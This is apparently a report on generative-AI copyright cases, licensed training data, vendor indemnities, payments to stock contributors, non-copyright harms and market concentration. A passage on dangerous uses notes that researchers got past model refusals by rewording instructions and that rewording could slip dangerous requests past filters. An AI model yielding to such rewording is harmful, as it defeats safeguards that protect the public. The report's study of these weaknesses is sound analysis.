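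In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, the district court held that Ross had infringed 2,243 headnotes, and the Third Circuit agreed on September 29, 2026. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had copied the headnotes to build a direct competitor to Westlaw that served much the same purpose. It advertised against Westlaw, and some law firms switched. The trial judge had also counted harm to a potential market for AI training data.

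The ruling binds federal trial courts only in the Third Circuit, which includes Delaware but not California or New York, where most of the AI suits are. A developer of a general chatbot can also argue that it isn't trying to replace any particular book. That argument is harder to make for an image generator marketed as an alternative to stock photography. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court's treatment of merger, the rule that copyright doesn't protect wording when an idea can be expressed in very few ways. The criticism is reasonable for headnotes, since Thomson Reuters tells its editors generally to follow the court's own language, but merger wouldn't help a developer that had copied novels or photographs.

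### The pending case against OpenAI

The combined litigation against OpenAI in New York may be the most important pending case for business customers, because many other companies sell products built on OpenAI's models. It includes the *New York Times* suit of December 2023, which also names Microsoft. Unlike the authors in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, the newspapers allege that the models reproduce their articles word for word and draw away their readers.

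In October 2025 Judge Sidney Stein refused to dismiss book authors' claims over OpenAI's outputs. Cleary Gottlieb expected the court to reach the fair use question in August 2026, but the parties were still arguing it in October, when the Copyright Alliance (2026) filed a brief supporting the plaintiffs. The Alliance, which represents copyright owners, argues that markets for training licences already exist and that knowingly using pirated material should weigh heavily against fair use. If Stein agreed on either point, he would depart from at least part of Chhabria's reasoning.

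### Does a model contain its training data?

Courts in London and Munich have disagreed about whether a trained model is a copy of the works used to train it. If it is, a copyright owner may be able to stop a company from offering the model in a country even if the training took place elsewhere.

Getty Images sued Stability AI in both England and the United States. According to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*, Getty had accepted by the time of the English trial that there was no evidence of training in the UK. It dropped its claims over training and outputs but still argued that Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had brought into the country. The High Court rejected this argument on November 4, 2025, because the model's parameters had never contained or stored Getty's photographs, according to Adde (2026), *Getty Images v Stability AI*.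 Getty won only a narrow trademark claim over early versions of the model.

The judge allowed an appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". According to Tobitt (2025), she thought the question could have "far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and software. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the appeal in November 2026. In the United States, Getty refiled its case in California in August 2025, two and a half years after first suing in Delaware.

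The Munich Regional Court reached the opposite conclusion a week after the English judgment. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had sued OpenAI over song lyrics. The court held that memorising protected lyrics inside a model can count as reproducing them, according to RAUE, the firm that represents GEMA. OpenAI has appealed.

On July 31, 2026, the same court ruled against Suno, an American company whose model generates music. Suno admitted training on recordings of six well-known songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young", that it had copied from YouTube by bypassing a technical lock. When GEMA's staff entered a song's title, lyrics and style, the model produced recognisable versions of the tune. The judges concluded that the songs were stored in the model, so keeping the model on German servers was infringement. They also applied US law to the training done in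 the United States and found no fair use. They distinguished *Bartz* and *Kadrey* because Suno's outputs closely resembled the originals and competed with them.

Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) reports that GEMA ran each of its prompts between 4 and 176 times and submitted the closest matches. That is a fair way to show that a model can reproduce a song, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary customer would get a copy by accident, which is what the customer's risk depends on.

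The English and German rulings may differ partly because the models differ. In the 2023 extraction study, Stable Diffusion reproduced only about a hundred images, whereas some language models have stored whole books. A court could reach a different answer under the same law if it looked at a different model or had better evidence about the same one. The judgments against Suno and OpenAI aren't final. In a separate case, an adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested that Google could be liable for infringing answers from its Gemini models, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*, but the court doesn't have to follow that advice.

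### Characters: the studios and Midjourney

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros. followed that September. A court has since combined the cases, which concern the well-known characters that web-trained image generators readily draw. They were still at the evidence stage in autumn 2026. On September 29 a magistrate judge approved a procedure under which Midjourney must copy all the images and video it used to train versions 4 to 8 into storage controlled by the studios' lawyers, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026). Grant's *Midjourney strikes back* (2026) reports that Midjourney has in turn demanded that the studios reveal their own use of AI.

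The studios claim, among other things, that Midjourney is responsible for its users' infringement. Midjourney wants the judge to narrow that part of the case, citing a March 2026 Supreme Court decision that limited when internet providers are liable for their customers' infringement. The studios reply that the decision still allows claims against a company that intentionally promotes infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. If Midjourney wins this argument, the studios can still argue that Midjourney itself makes the copies. If that argument also failed, the users would be the main people left to sue, and Midjourney's 2023 terms required users to indemnify the company.

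The Munich court took a very different view of users. It rejected Suno's argument that GEMA was responsible for the outputs because it had written the prompts. The prompts were simple and open-ended, so the court blamed Suno's training data and model design. This is encouraging for customers in Germany, but it wouldn't necessarily protect a business that released one of the songs in an advertisement, because publishing the song would be the business's own act.

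### What have customers faced?

A freelance artist sued Hachette Book Group in a dispute similar to the retailer's with the illustrator. He alleged that Hachette had used AI to make covers for Sandra Brown's novels that were derived from his artwork. In July 2026 a New York federal judge dismissed the claims because the artist had not shown substantial similarity between his art and the covers. Law360's headline, *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now*, suggests that he may be able to try again.

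The judge's reasoning would have protected Hachette whichever type of model it had used. Training data would have mattered only if the pictures had looked alike and the two sides had disputed whether the model had been trained on the artist's work or Hachette's staff had seen it.

An indemnity might not have covered Hachette's legal costs, because some vendors exclude modified output and a publisher normally adds a title and an author's name to a cover picture.

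Companies that build another firm's model into their own service run a larger risk. The artists who sued Stability AI in 2023 also sued DeviantArt, an online art community that offers an image generator based on Stable Diffusion. In August 2024 Judge William Orrick let much of the case continue, including the theory that the model contains "compressed copies" of the artists' pictures. Under that theory, a company could infringe by running or distributing a model that someone else trained. Evox Productions, which photographs cars, sued DeviantArt, Stability AI and Runway in July 2026. It alleges that they used at least 100,000 of its pictures for training, according to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*.

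Chinese courts have held operators of AI image services liable for infringement. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court ruled against a website that let subscribers generate pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. The site had bought access to a model another company had trained, but the court held the site responsible for the pictures and awarded 10,000 yuan, or about $1,400. A court in Hangzhou later held a platform liable for helping users infringe after they uploaded Ultraman pictures to train add-on models. The sums were small, but the Guangzhou case shows that a business can be liable for a model's output even if it only bought access to the model.

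Court records are a poor guide to how often vendors have paid under their indemnities. A vendor that settles a complaint before anyone sues leaves no public record, and Adobe's 2024 terms forbid customers to make statements about a claim without its consent. When a case reaches court, the documents name the customer, but the vendor may be paying the lawyers. A shortage of public examples would therefore be weak evidence of whether the indemnities work, because it could mean that there were few claims, that vendors settled quietly, or that vendors refused to pay and customers gave up.

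These cases suggest that a business that publishes a few AI-made pictures and checks them for obvious resemblances runs a fairly small risk of losing in court, whether or not the model was trained on licensed data. The risk is higher for a company that lets its users generate whatever they like. The licensed model's clearest advantage is in lawsuits over training, like the one that cost Anthropic $1.5 billion. Vendors defend those suits themselves, so customers would mostly be affected through higher prices or the loss of the product.

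### Losing access to the model

An order to withdraw a model could hurt customers who had done nothing wrong and had not been sued. The Munich court prohibited Suno from storing the six songs in its models and from offering the model trained on them in Germany. The penalty is up to €250,000 per breach, according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case*. The six songs are a tiny part of the training data, but Suno cannot delete them from a model's parameters as it would delete files from a folder. If the ruling stands, Suno might have to retrain the model, buy a licence or leave the German market.

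Suppose a German games studio has built Suno's generator into a game, so that the music changes as the player moves. If Suno withdrew the model a month before release, the studio could keep music it had already generated, apart from anything that resembled a protected song. But it would have to find another generator, rewrite the code that connects it to the game and retest every scene. An indemnity wouldn't cover this, because nobody has made a claim against the studio, and a subscription refund would do little to make up for a missed release date.

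Withdrawal is still unlikely for the largest models. Anthropic paid a settlement and kept selling Claude. Suno settled with Warner Music in November 2025 with a licensing deal, and by mid-August 2026, less than three weeks after the Munich judgment, it had announced another with the German music company BMG. Copyright owners often gain more from a paying licensee than from a company they have shut down. But the threat of an injunction improves their bargaining position, and a vendor may decide that a small market isn't worth the price.

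A licensed model reduces this risk more than an indemnity does, because its developer has permission for the copying that a court would otherwise stop. Some risk remains because the permission may be faulty, as the dispute over Adobe's contributor contracts shows. Firefly customers who rely on a partner model from Google or OpenAI also remain exposed to lawsuits against those companies.

Customers can prepare by keeping copies of their prompts and finished work, testing a second model before they need it, and asking for a right to end the contract if the vendor withdraws the product. They could also download an open-weight model, which no vendor can switch off, but they may then face copyright claims themselves. The Munich court treated storing a model on German servers as infringement where the model had memorised the songs. In England, a claim like Getty's can also be brought against a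 business that possesses an infringing copy if it knew or had reason to believe the copy was infringing. A company running a downloaded model could face either claim if the courts come to agree that such models contain copies.

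## What happens to the creators, and to harms other than copyright?

Vendors promise commercial safety to the businesses that buy their models. Licensed models also affect the photographers whose work trains them and the people their output might depict, mislead or injure.

### What contributors earned

Stock libraries pay for photographs by formula because they can't pay for each use in a generator. There is no meaningful way to trace an output back to one training image, according to CQUniversity's *Is there a way to pay content creators*. Getty Images' chief executive, Craig Peters, said in 2023 that the company had tested several attribution methods and found none good enough, The Verge Today's *How will Getty pay photographers* (2023) reported.

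Adobe pays contributors a yearly bonus for Firefly training. When it announced the first one in September 2023, MatHayward (2023), in *Announcing bonus payment for Adobe Firefly training*, told contributors that their agreement already covered training but that Firefly wouldn't exist without them, which makes the bonus a thank-you rather than a fee. Adobe made its fourth payment on September 17, 2026, but it still says it pays at its own discretion and won't discuss future bonuses. To set the amount, it looks at the work it considered for training over the previous 12 months and how many licences that work sold in the same period, but it gives no rate per picture.

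The formula favours people who keep uploading. Adobe (2024) said it planned to base later bonuses on newly approved work. A photographer who uploaded her whole archive in 2019 may therefore have earned nothing after the first bonus, although Adobe can keep training new models on her pictures.

The training bonuses are small. The best figure RedShark News could find on contributors' forums in 2025 was around $400 for 10,000 photographs, or four cents each. In an example from Adobe's *Royalty rates for content*, one ordinary sale earns the photographer 99 cents. A picture that never sells might still earn a few cents from training, so the bonus is worth most to people with very large portfolios.

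Shutterstock sells collections of pictures to AI developers and pays contributors an average of 20% of the revenue, divided according to how much of each person's work a developer bought. A contributor named Kneschke calculated a median payment of $0.0069 per image and multiplied it by the 615 million images in the library to estimate a total of about $4.24 million, according to PetaPixel's *Shutterstock May Have Paid Out Over $4 Million* (2023). The estimate is rough because it assumes that every image was in a deal, and a median would understate the total if a few images earned much more than the rest.

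A Getty Images employee told AIwire that the company would pay contributors a percentage of its generator's revenue for as long as the product exists. Each contributor's share depends on how much of the training set is theirs and how well their work has sold. Alex (2024), a stock photographer who blogs about the business, complained more than a year after the launch that Getty had not paid anyone or said when it would. A reader later commented that the money had arrived and was "just pennies".

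One anonymous comment is weak evidence, but a rough calculation makes it believable. Getty Images lists 479 million training images in its July 2026 summary. If the company divided $1 million in royalties evenly among them, each image would earn about a fifth of a cent.

### Could contributors refuse?

Adobe Stock contributors couldn't opt out of AI training except by taking their work down. Eric Urquhart, an artist who joined in 2012, told VentureBeat that nobody was thinking about AI back then. Others who spoke to the site accepted that the contract might allow training but said Adobe should have warned them and let them opt out from the start.

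Shutterstock offers contributors more choice. It started selling datasets in July 2021, relying on a clause much like Adobe's that let it develop new features and products. It didn't add an opt-out until January 2023, and the opt-out applies only to future datasets. Shutterstock says about 1% of contributors have used it.

That figure may overstate how many people agree with the policy. Shutterstock includes everyone by default, and someone who earns less than a cent per picture has little reason to look for the opt-out setting. In *Should we consider a class action lawsuit against Shutterstock?*, a discussion on a music composers' forum, one participant argued that the company should have asked people to opt in before it sold their work. The share who opted in would have been better evidence of consent. Gerald Carter, who sent back Shutterstock's payment in 2021, seems to have had a real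 choice, but he controlled an archive of nearly 12,000 pictures.

The people in the photographs had even less say. The fruit seller signed a release for the photographer, possibly years before image generators existed, and the libraries' schemes pay the photographer.

### Can a licensed model replace the people who supplied it?

Dean Samed, who had contributed more than 2,000 images to Adobe Stock, told VentureBeat in 2023 that Adobe was using contributors' work "to create content that will compete with us in the marketplace". Rob Dobi, who had photographed abandoned buildings for 20 years, typed descriptions of such scenes into Firefly and got pictures similar to his own. He also said his stock photographs were selling less well.

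Copyright gives Dobi little help, since it doesn't protect a subject or a general style. A customer who wants a picture of a derelict hospital can generate one without paying him for a licence, whether or not he consented to the training. A licensed model could take more of his business than a web-trained one. Adobe trained Firefly on the kind of picture that stock customers buy, and the promise of commercial safety attracts companies that would otherwise have kept using photographs.

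Individual reports like these can't show how much of the decline Firefly caused. Contributors were also losing sales to other people's AI images, which were outselling photographs on Adobe Stock, according to PetaPixel's *Photographers Upset That Adobe Firefly AI is Competing Against Them* (2023). Adobe said in 2024 that contributors' earnings were at an all-time high, PetaPixel reported. But that total includes the earnings of people who upload AI images, so it could rise while photographers earn less.

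Adobe's bonus covers AI-generated uploads, so someone who made pictures with Midjourney can receive a training payment, while the artists whose work Midjourney scraped get nothing. One reason Shutterstock gives for its policy on AI-generated work is that it usually can't verify which model made a picture, so it can't ensure that the artists whose work trained the model were paid. Getty Images also refuses AI-generated files, including those made with Firefly.

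Defenders of licensing reply that consent and payment still matter. RedShark News pointed out that many developers train on creators' work without asking or paying them. In Fortune (2024), Getty's chief executive cited a statement by more than 30,000 artists calling unlicensed training a "major, unjust threat" to their livelihoods. His company sells licences, but the artists objected specifically to unlicensed use.

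This is a good argument about fairness, but it doesn't settle the question of income, because a few cents a picture won't replace lost sales. A licence would help creators more if they could bargain over it. They might have the leverage to do that as a large group, since one photographer who withdraws from a library of hundreds of millions of images has none. Apollo's *Why is the world’s largest image library partnering with OpenAI?* suggests that organisations such as Britain's Design and Artists Copyright Society could negotiate licences for their members and pass on the fees.

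### Sexual images of children

LAION-5B is a list of links to more than five billion captioned web images. Stability AI used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion. Until late 2023, according to Fortune (2023), anti-abuse researchers thought that generators produced sexual images of children only by combining adult pornography with ordinary photographs of children.

Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, showed that the training data itself contained abuse images. Thiel, then at the Stanford Internet Observatory, compared hashes (digital fingerprints) of the training images with databases of known abuse material. He then found more candidates by searching for images similar to the matches and by using classifiers. The researchers didn't view the material. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed matches where it could, according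 to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reported that the study found 3,226 suspected abuse images, 1,008 of which outside experts validated. Thiel thought the images probably had some influence on what the models produced, but not necessarily a drastic one. He worried that repeated copies could reinforce images of particular victims.

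LAION, the German nonprofit behind the list, withdrew it and released a cleaned version in August 2024. It removed 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection groups and from Thiel (LAION, 2024). LAION called that number an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead. But those lists contain only images that someone has already identified, so the number doesn't include abuse material that nobody has reported.

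LAION had filtered the collection before its first release, but concluded that filters alone weren't reliable enough. Some filters have the same problem in their own training data. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* describes nearly 680 known or suspected abusive or otherwise harmful images of minors in a collection that researchers use to train nudity detectors.

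Developers now scan more carefully. According to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), Amazon filed hundreds of thousands of reports of suspected child sexual abuse images in its AI training data in 2025 and removed the material before training. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* points out that many may have been false matches, because Amazon deliberately set a low threshold. Amazon had obtained nearly all the data from outside sources and couldn't say where the files came from. The US clearinghouse that receives such reports said investigators could do nothing with them.

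A licensed library should do better on abuse material, because it knows which account uploaded each picture and can tell the police. Its moderators also see the pictures before they go on sale. But Adobe, which also scans Firefly's data for abuse material, doesn't publish a count, so there is no figure to compare with LAION's.

A model trained on clean data can still produce harmful images, because it can combine things it learned separately. Child-safety groups therefore recommend keeping pictures of children out of datasets that include adult sexual content. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested this kind of filtering with a harmless stand-in for the abusive images. The best detection method missed about 6% of the pictures of children. They concluded that current filtering gives limited protection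 in closed models and none in open-weight models, which users can modify. A vendor that keeps its model on its own servers therefore also needs to block prompts and check outputs, whatever licences it holds.

The indemnities don't pay for any of this, and a customer who made such images would be committing a crime and breaking the vendor's terms.

### Fakes of real people

Getty Images says it and its partner Bria left public figures out of the training images and stripped names and other identifying details from the data. A model trained this way has little chance to connect a politician's name with a face. In a submission to the US government, Getty Images (2025) went further and said its models "cannot" produce deepfakes (realistic fakes of real people). Nobody seems to have tested that claim independently.

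Licensing may help less when the target is a private person, because someone who wants a fake of a classmate can supply the face by uploading a photograph, if the tool allows it. Fortune reported that AI tools were already turning social media pictures of clothed teenagers into nudes by 2023. A developer can make this harder by keeping nudity out of the training data or refusing sexual edits of any uploaded picture, but not by filtering for famous names.

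Web collections also include private people's photographs without their knowledge. Human Rights Watch (2024) found pictures of 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children in LAION's dataset. LAION removed the links the group reported, although it said only some of them led to private information. A stock library would normally have a signed release for a recognisable person.

Adobe's indemnity for Firefly covers some publicity and privacy claims, which most other vendors' indemnities don't. But it protects the customer, not the person in the picture, who would have to sue and win to receive anything.

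### Bias

A generator is biased when it shows some groups less often than others or in stereotyped roles. Getty Images describes its training images as diverse in culture, ethnicity, age, gender and location, but no independent test seems to have measured how that affects the output. Stock libraries hold the images that photographers expected advertisers to buy. Carter built Diversity Photos to show people whom stock photography had overlooked, and a model trained on typical stock photos would probably underrepresent them too. Old books in openly licensed text collections could also pass on the attitudes of their time.

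Curating data for one purpose can also introduce bias. When Creţu and colleagues removed pictures of children, their models became less likely to draw young women in response to prompts such as "woman" and "mother". A vendor can rewrite prompts to ask for a wider range of people, but it has to decide which prompts to rewrite.

Suppose a letting agency uses AI to generate advertisements that show only white families, and a tenant sues for discrimination. None of the main vendors' indemnities would cover the claim, because it isn't about intellectual property, likeness or privacy.

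### False or misleading pictures

In November 2023 the Australian news site Crikey reported that Adobe Stock was selling realistic AI-generated pictures of the war between Israel and Hamas. Some small websites had published one without telling readers it was artificial. Adobe had labelled the pictures as AI-generated in its shop, but that label doesn't help someone who sees the image on another site.

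The problem arose even though the buyers had a licence, and licensed training data wouldn't have prevented it. If Firefly can produce a convincing image of a derelict hospital, it can probably produce one of a bombed hospital. Leaving news photographs out of the training data, as Getty does, makes it harder to fake a particular person or event, but an image of a generic ruined street can mislead people just as well with a false caption.

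Adobe changed its rules in 2024. Contributors may no longer give AI images titles that imply they show a newsworthy event, and customers may not use stock content to "mislead or deceive", PetaPixel reported. Adobe reviews mislabelled images and handles misuse by customers case by case. The rule for contributors deals with the titles that made the war pictures easy to mistake for news, but a customer can still write a false caption after downloading an image.

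Adobe also helped found the Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes records showing who made a picture and how. These records help only if the site that publishes the picture displays them. No vendor's indemnity compensates readers who believed a false picture, and a publisher that had to issue a correction would bear the cost itself.

### Dangerous uses

The risk that a language model will help someone break into a computer network or make a poison depends little on whether its developer paid for the training text. Comma, the model trained on openly licensed text, did better at programming than a web-trained model of the same size.

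A developer who wants to remove dangerous knowledge has to filter the training data by subject, not by licence. Creţu and colleagues note that other researchers have called such filtering the "gold standard" for disabling unwanted capabilities. Their own results were much less encouraging, but they tested pictures of children, which are easy to find and easy for a model to relearn. Specialised technical knowledge could be harder to relearn.

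Licensed language models may be safer for now only because they are less capable, and that advantage would shrink as they improved. Filters can refuse dangerous requests, but the researchers who extracted whole books from commercial models got past refusals by rewording their instructions, and rewording could also get dangerous requests past filters.

An indemnity against infringement claims doesn't cover a hospital that loses its records to a hacker. The hospital isn't the vendor's customer, and its complaint isn't about copyright.

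### Harms and protections

In the table, "evidence" means someone has measured or documented the effect, and "mechanism" means there is only a plausible reason to expect it. The entries for indemnities are based on the wording of the contracts.

| Harm | Does licensed or curated data reduce it? | Does an indemnity pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Training on creators' work without permission or payment | Partly. Libraries do pay, but usually very little, and Adobe's contributors can't opt out (evidence) | No, it protects customers |
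| Creators losing sales to the generator | Probably not (mechanism, plus contributors' own accounts) | No |
| Abuse images in the training data | Licensing should help (mechanism). Scanning for known images finds some (evidence) | No |
| Sexual images of children in the output | Removing pictures of children gives limited protection in closed models and none in open-weight ones (evidence) | No |
| Fakes of public figures | Leaving them out should help (mechanism) | Sometimes for Firefly, usually not elsewhere |
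| Fakes of private people | Leaving out nudity should help against sexual fakes (mechanism) | Sometimes for Firefly, usually not elsewhere |
| Bias | Could reduce or increase it (mechanism). One kind of filtering changed how models drew women (evidence) | No |
| False or misleading pictures | Not through licensing, as Adobe's war pictures showed (evidence). Leaving out news pictures may help (mechanism) | No |
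| Dangerous uses | Not through licensing. Selecting by subject may help (mechanism) | No |

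## Does the strategy favour large companies?

A preference for licensed data could help photographers but still leave the market to a few very large companies. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, thinks training is almost certainly fair use, and warned in 2025 that the lawsuits would decide whether "only companies with deep pockets" could shape AI. Copyright owners disagree, and Kupferschmid (2026) argues in *AI Licensing Isn't the Enemy of AI Innovation, It's the Backbone* that licensing supports innovation.

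Size could help in two ways. A large company can buy training data that others can't afford, or may already own it. Customers are also more likely to believe a large company that promises to pay their legal costs.

### What training data costs

EFF put the market for training licences at $2.5 billion. Companies seldom publish the contracts, so most known prices come from press reports.

| Seller and buyer | Reported price | Exclusive? | Term or status |
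|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp to OpenAI, 2024 | More than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's products | Not disclosed | Runs to 2029 |
| *New York Times* to Amazon, 2025 | $20–25 million a year | Not disclosed | Several years |
| Reddit to Google, 2024 | About $60 million a year | No, Reddit also licensed OpenAI | Two or three years, so the first term ends by early 2027 |
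| HarperCollins to Microsoft, 2024 | $5,000 per book, half of it for the author | Not disclosed | Three years |
| Shutterstock to Apple, Amazon, Google and Meta | $25–50 million each at first | No | Not disclosed |
| Warner Music to Suno, 2025 | Not disclosed | No, Warner also licensed Udio, a rival | Not disclosed |
| Lionsgate to Runway, 2024 | Not disclosed | Only Lionsgate may use the resulting model | Still active in late 2025 |
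| Disney to OpenAI, 2025 | Disney was to invest $1 billion in OpenAI | For the first year of three | Ended in March 2026 |

The *Wall Street Journal*, which News Corp owns, reported the first two prices, and Reuters reported those for Reddit and Shutterstock. Companies rarely announce that a licence has lapsed, so the stated term is often the best guide to whether a deal is still in force.

Disney's deal with OpenAI was mainly a licence for output. It would have let people make videos of more than 200 Disney characters with Sora, OpenAI's video generator. OpenAI announced on March 24, 2026 that it was closing Sora, and the partnership ended before Disney had made its investment, according to a Chinese-language column by 超聚焦 (2026), *奥特曼没实现的迪士尼梦，被张一鸣做了*. Lang (2026), in *Disney And TikTok Partner On Fan-Made Shorts For Disney+*, also says the deal collapsed. Disney's later agreement with TikTok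 covers videos that fans make from Disney films and series.

Pictures are cheap enough for a small company to license. Freepik, a stock-image company, told Reuters in 2024 that it had licensed most of its 200 million images for two to four cents each. At three cents each, the 26 million pictures used to train the smallest CommonCanvas model would cost about $780,000. A billion pictures, roughly the number Adobe used for Firefly Image Model 5, would cost $30 million. A well-funded start-up could easily pay the first sum and could pay the second with some difficulty.

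Text is different because language models need so much of it. A 90,000-word book is about 120,000 tokens, so the one trillion tokens used to train the smaller Comma model equal more than eight million books. At HarperCollins' price, licensing that many books would cost about $42 billion, many times EFF's figure for the whole market. Bulk prices would be much lower, and most text is worth less than a published book, but no company is likely to license all of a leading language model's training text this way. Developers instead license some of the best material and take the rest from the web. If courts required a licence for everything, even the largest developers would have trouble complying.

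Most sellers whose terms are known license to more than one buyer, which limits the advantage any one licence gives. But a $25 million licence, even a non-exclusive one, is available only to companies that can afford it. Sellers also have a reason to prefer large customers, because a small contract takes nearly as much legal work as a big one.

Licence fees matter less for the most capable models, where computing costs are already a large barrier. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. The fees probably matter most to mid-sized companies that can afford a modest training run but not licensed data as well.

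### Companies that already own the data

Some of the largest developers don't need to buy much training data. Google trains models on some YouTube videos, and Meta trains on public posts from Facebook and Instagram. Both companies rely on terms that users accepted when they joined, much as Adobe relies on its contributor agreement. A new company can't get a comparable collection by writing similar terms, because it has no users.

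Owners can also refuse to sell. Ross Intelligence, a start-up that built a legal search engine to compete with Westlaw, first asked Thomson Reuters for a licence to train on Westlaw's content, but Thomson Reuters refused, according to Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025). Judge Montgomery-Reeves noted in the appeal decision that Thomson Reuters meanwhile used the same headnotes to train its own AI search function. Ross closed its platform in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit, according to Brinsa's *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (2026), and lost the appeal five years later.

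Ross's story only partly supports the worry about large companies. Ross already had about ten million court opinions that anyone may use, and it could have paid people to write training questions from them, but it used the headnotes because that was faster. Brinsa quotes the court's reply that "ease is not a justification for copying". The refusal made Ross's product more expensive to build, but Ross blamed its closure on the cost of the litigation.

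TheWrap reported in 2025 that Lionsgate's project with Runway had run into trouble, partly because the studio's catalogue was too small to train a capable model, though Lionsgate defended the partnership. A studio can instead adapt an existing model. *Disney, Adobe Launch Strategic Partnership to Advance AI-Powered Storytelling* (Manfredi, 2026) describes a November 2026 agreement under which Adobe's Firefly Foundry will work with Disney to tailor Adobe's general model to Disney's own properties. A small animation studio could in principle do the same with its own drawings, but it would have less to offer and would depend on a large vendor for the base model.

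The number of sellers also matters. Getty Images and Shutterstock announced a $3.7 billion merger in January 2025. Developers that license pictures from stock agencies, as Bria does from Getty, would have had one fewer major supplier to bargain with.

Getty abandoned its merger with Shutterstock, as Ray (2026) reported on July 1 in *Getty Images Pulls Plug on $3.7 Billion Shutterstock Merger* and Everything-PR reported in November in *Getty Shutterstock Merger Ends After UK CMA Condition* (2026). American antitrust authorities had cleared the deal, but the UK's Competition and Markets Authority demanded a sale that Getty wouldn't accept, according to Dina (2026) in *Getty scraps $3.7bn Shutterstock merger over UK conditions*. The regulator was worried about competition in news content and wanted the companies to sell Shutterstock's editorial business. The companies had earlier offered that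 sale themselves, according to Law360's *Getty Abandons Shutterstock Buy Amid Spinoff Mandate*.

Shutterstock and Getty therefore remain rivals in selling training data, but mostly by accident. The regulator demanded a sale that would have protected buyers of news pictures but left the two creative libraries, which matter more for image generators, under one owner.

### Who can afford to promise protection

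An indemnity protects customers only up to what the vendor can pay. Suppose a small image-model company has $5 million in annual revenue and promises to cover its customers without a cap. If 20 customers each face a claim like the illustrator's, with $60,000 in defence costs and a $20,000 award, the company owes $1.6 million, almost a third of its revenue. The same bill would be less than 0.01% of revenue for Adobe, which takes in more than $20 billion a year.

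The claims may also arrive together. One judgment against a model could prompt complaints about many customers' pictures, possibly just as the vendor was losing its main source of income. If the vendor went bankrupt, its customers would have to claim alongside its other creditors. A company like Google or Microsoft can cover such losses from its other businesses. Few start-ups could have survived the $1.5 billion settlement that Anthropic reached in the *Bartz* case in September 2025. Anthropic doesn't have other businesses on the scale of Google's or Microsoft's, but it announced $13 billion of new investment that month.

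A large customer's lawyers know this, so a small vendor may lose a contract even if its model is less likely to infringe. Adobe Firefly gives a hint of this effect. It has offered models from smaller developers such as Runway and Black Forest Labs, but in May 2026 Adobe's indemnity for partner models covered only Google's and OpenAI's. This gave cautious Firefly customers a reason to choose a model from Google, OpenAI or Adobe itself.

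Open-weight developers are less able to offer indemnities because free downloads bring in no fees to pay for claims. Size isn't the only factor, since Meta could easily afford an indemnity for Llama but doesn't offer one. A developer that publishes its parameters can't make users keep filters on, so it would be insuring uses it doesn't control.

The strategy also disadvantages small customers. Adobe's indemnity cap is far lower on some Creative Cloud plans than for large organisations, and OpenAI's output indemnity doesn't cover ChatGPT Business. A $100,000 lawsuit would be much harder for a two-person design studio to survive than for a supermarket chain, but the studio is likely to have less protection or none.

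A small vendor can work with a larger company that indemnifies customers itself. Getty Images sells its generator under its own name and with its own indemnity, though it works with Bria, a much smaller company, on the model. Bria also advertises an indemnity for its own products. The cost to Bria depends on how often its models infringe, and licensed data should make close copies of obscure pictures rarer. A vendor that expects few claims can afford a stronger indemnity than its size would suggest, although one expensive case could still be more than it can pay.

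### How licences can weaken the fair use defence

The fourth fair use factor is the effect of the use on the market for the work. If copyright owners can earn money by licensing their work for training, a developer that trains without paying may deprive them of that money. Each new licence makes it easier for owners to prove that a market for training licences exists.

Licence purchases could create a loop. EFF says that large developers are buying as many licences as they can to avoid future lawsuits. Copyright owners then cite those purchases as evidence of a market, and Copyright Alliance's *AI Licensing* (2025) keeps a list of them to illustrate "robust and expanding licensing markets". If judges accept the evidence, other developers need licences too, and their purchases make the list longer. A company that buys a licence to avoid a lawsuit from one newspaper could therefore make it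 harder for a start-up that had no part in the deal to operate without licences.

The usual objection is that the argument is circular. If training is fair use, the developer owed no fee and the owner lost nothing, so the missing fee can't help decide whether training is fair use. Someone could say the same about a book reviewer who quotes a paragraph without paying.

In a 1994 case about scientists at Texaco, an oil company, who had photocopied journal articles, a federal appeals court in New York counted the publishers' lost licence fees as harm. It limited this argument to markets that were "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". Photocopying qualified because publishers already sold permissions through a clearing house. A reviewer who quotes a few lines is safe under this rule because nobody normally sells licences for short quotations. But the rule also means that deals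 for training data help to show that a market exists, which strengthens the case for requiring more licences.

The objection is awkward in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* because the owner had refused to sell a licence. Thomson Reuters (2025) told the appeals court that Ross had harmed its market for training material and hindered licensing of Westlaw's content. At the June 2026 hearing, Ross's lawyer replied that there was no such market, since Ross was the only company that had used headnotes this way (Third Circuit, 2026, transcript). He added that the value lay in the memos, whose deliberately wrong answers had taught the system what to reject. He said it would be circular to let someone invent a use and then treat the invention as harm to a market.

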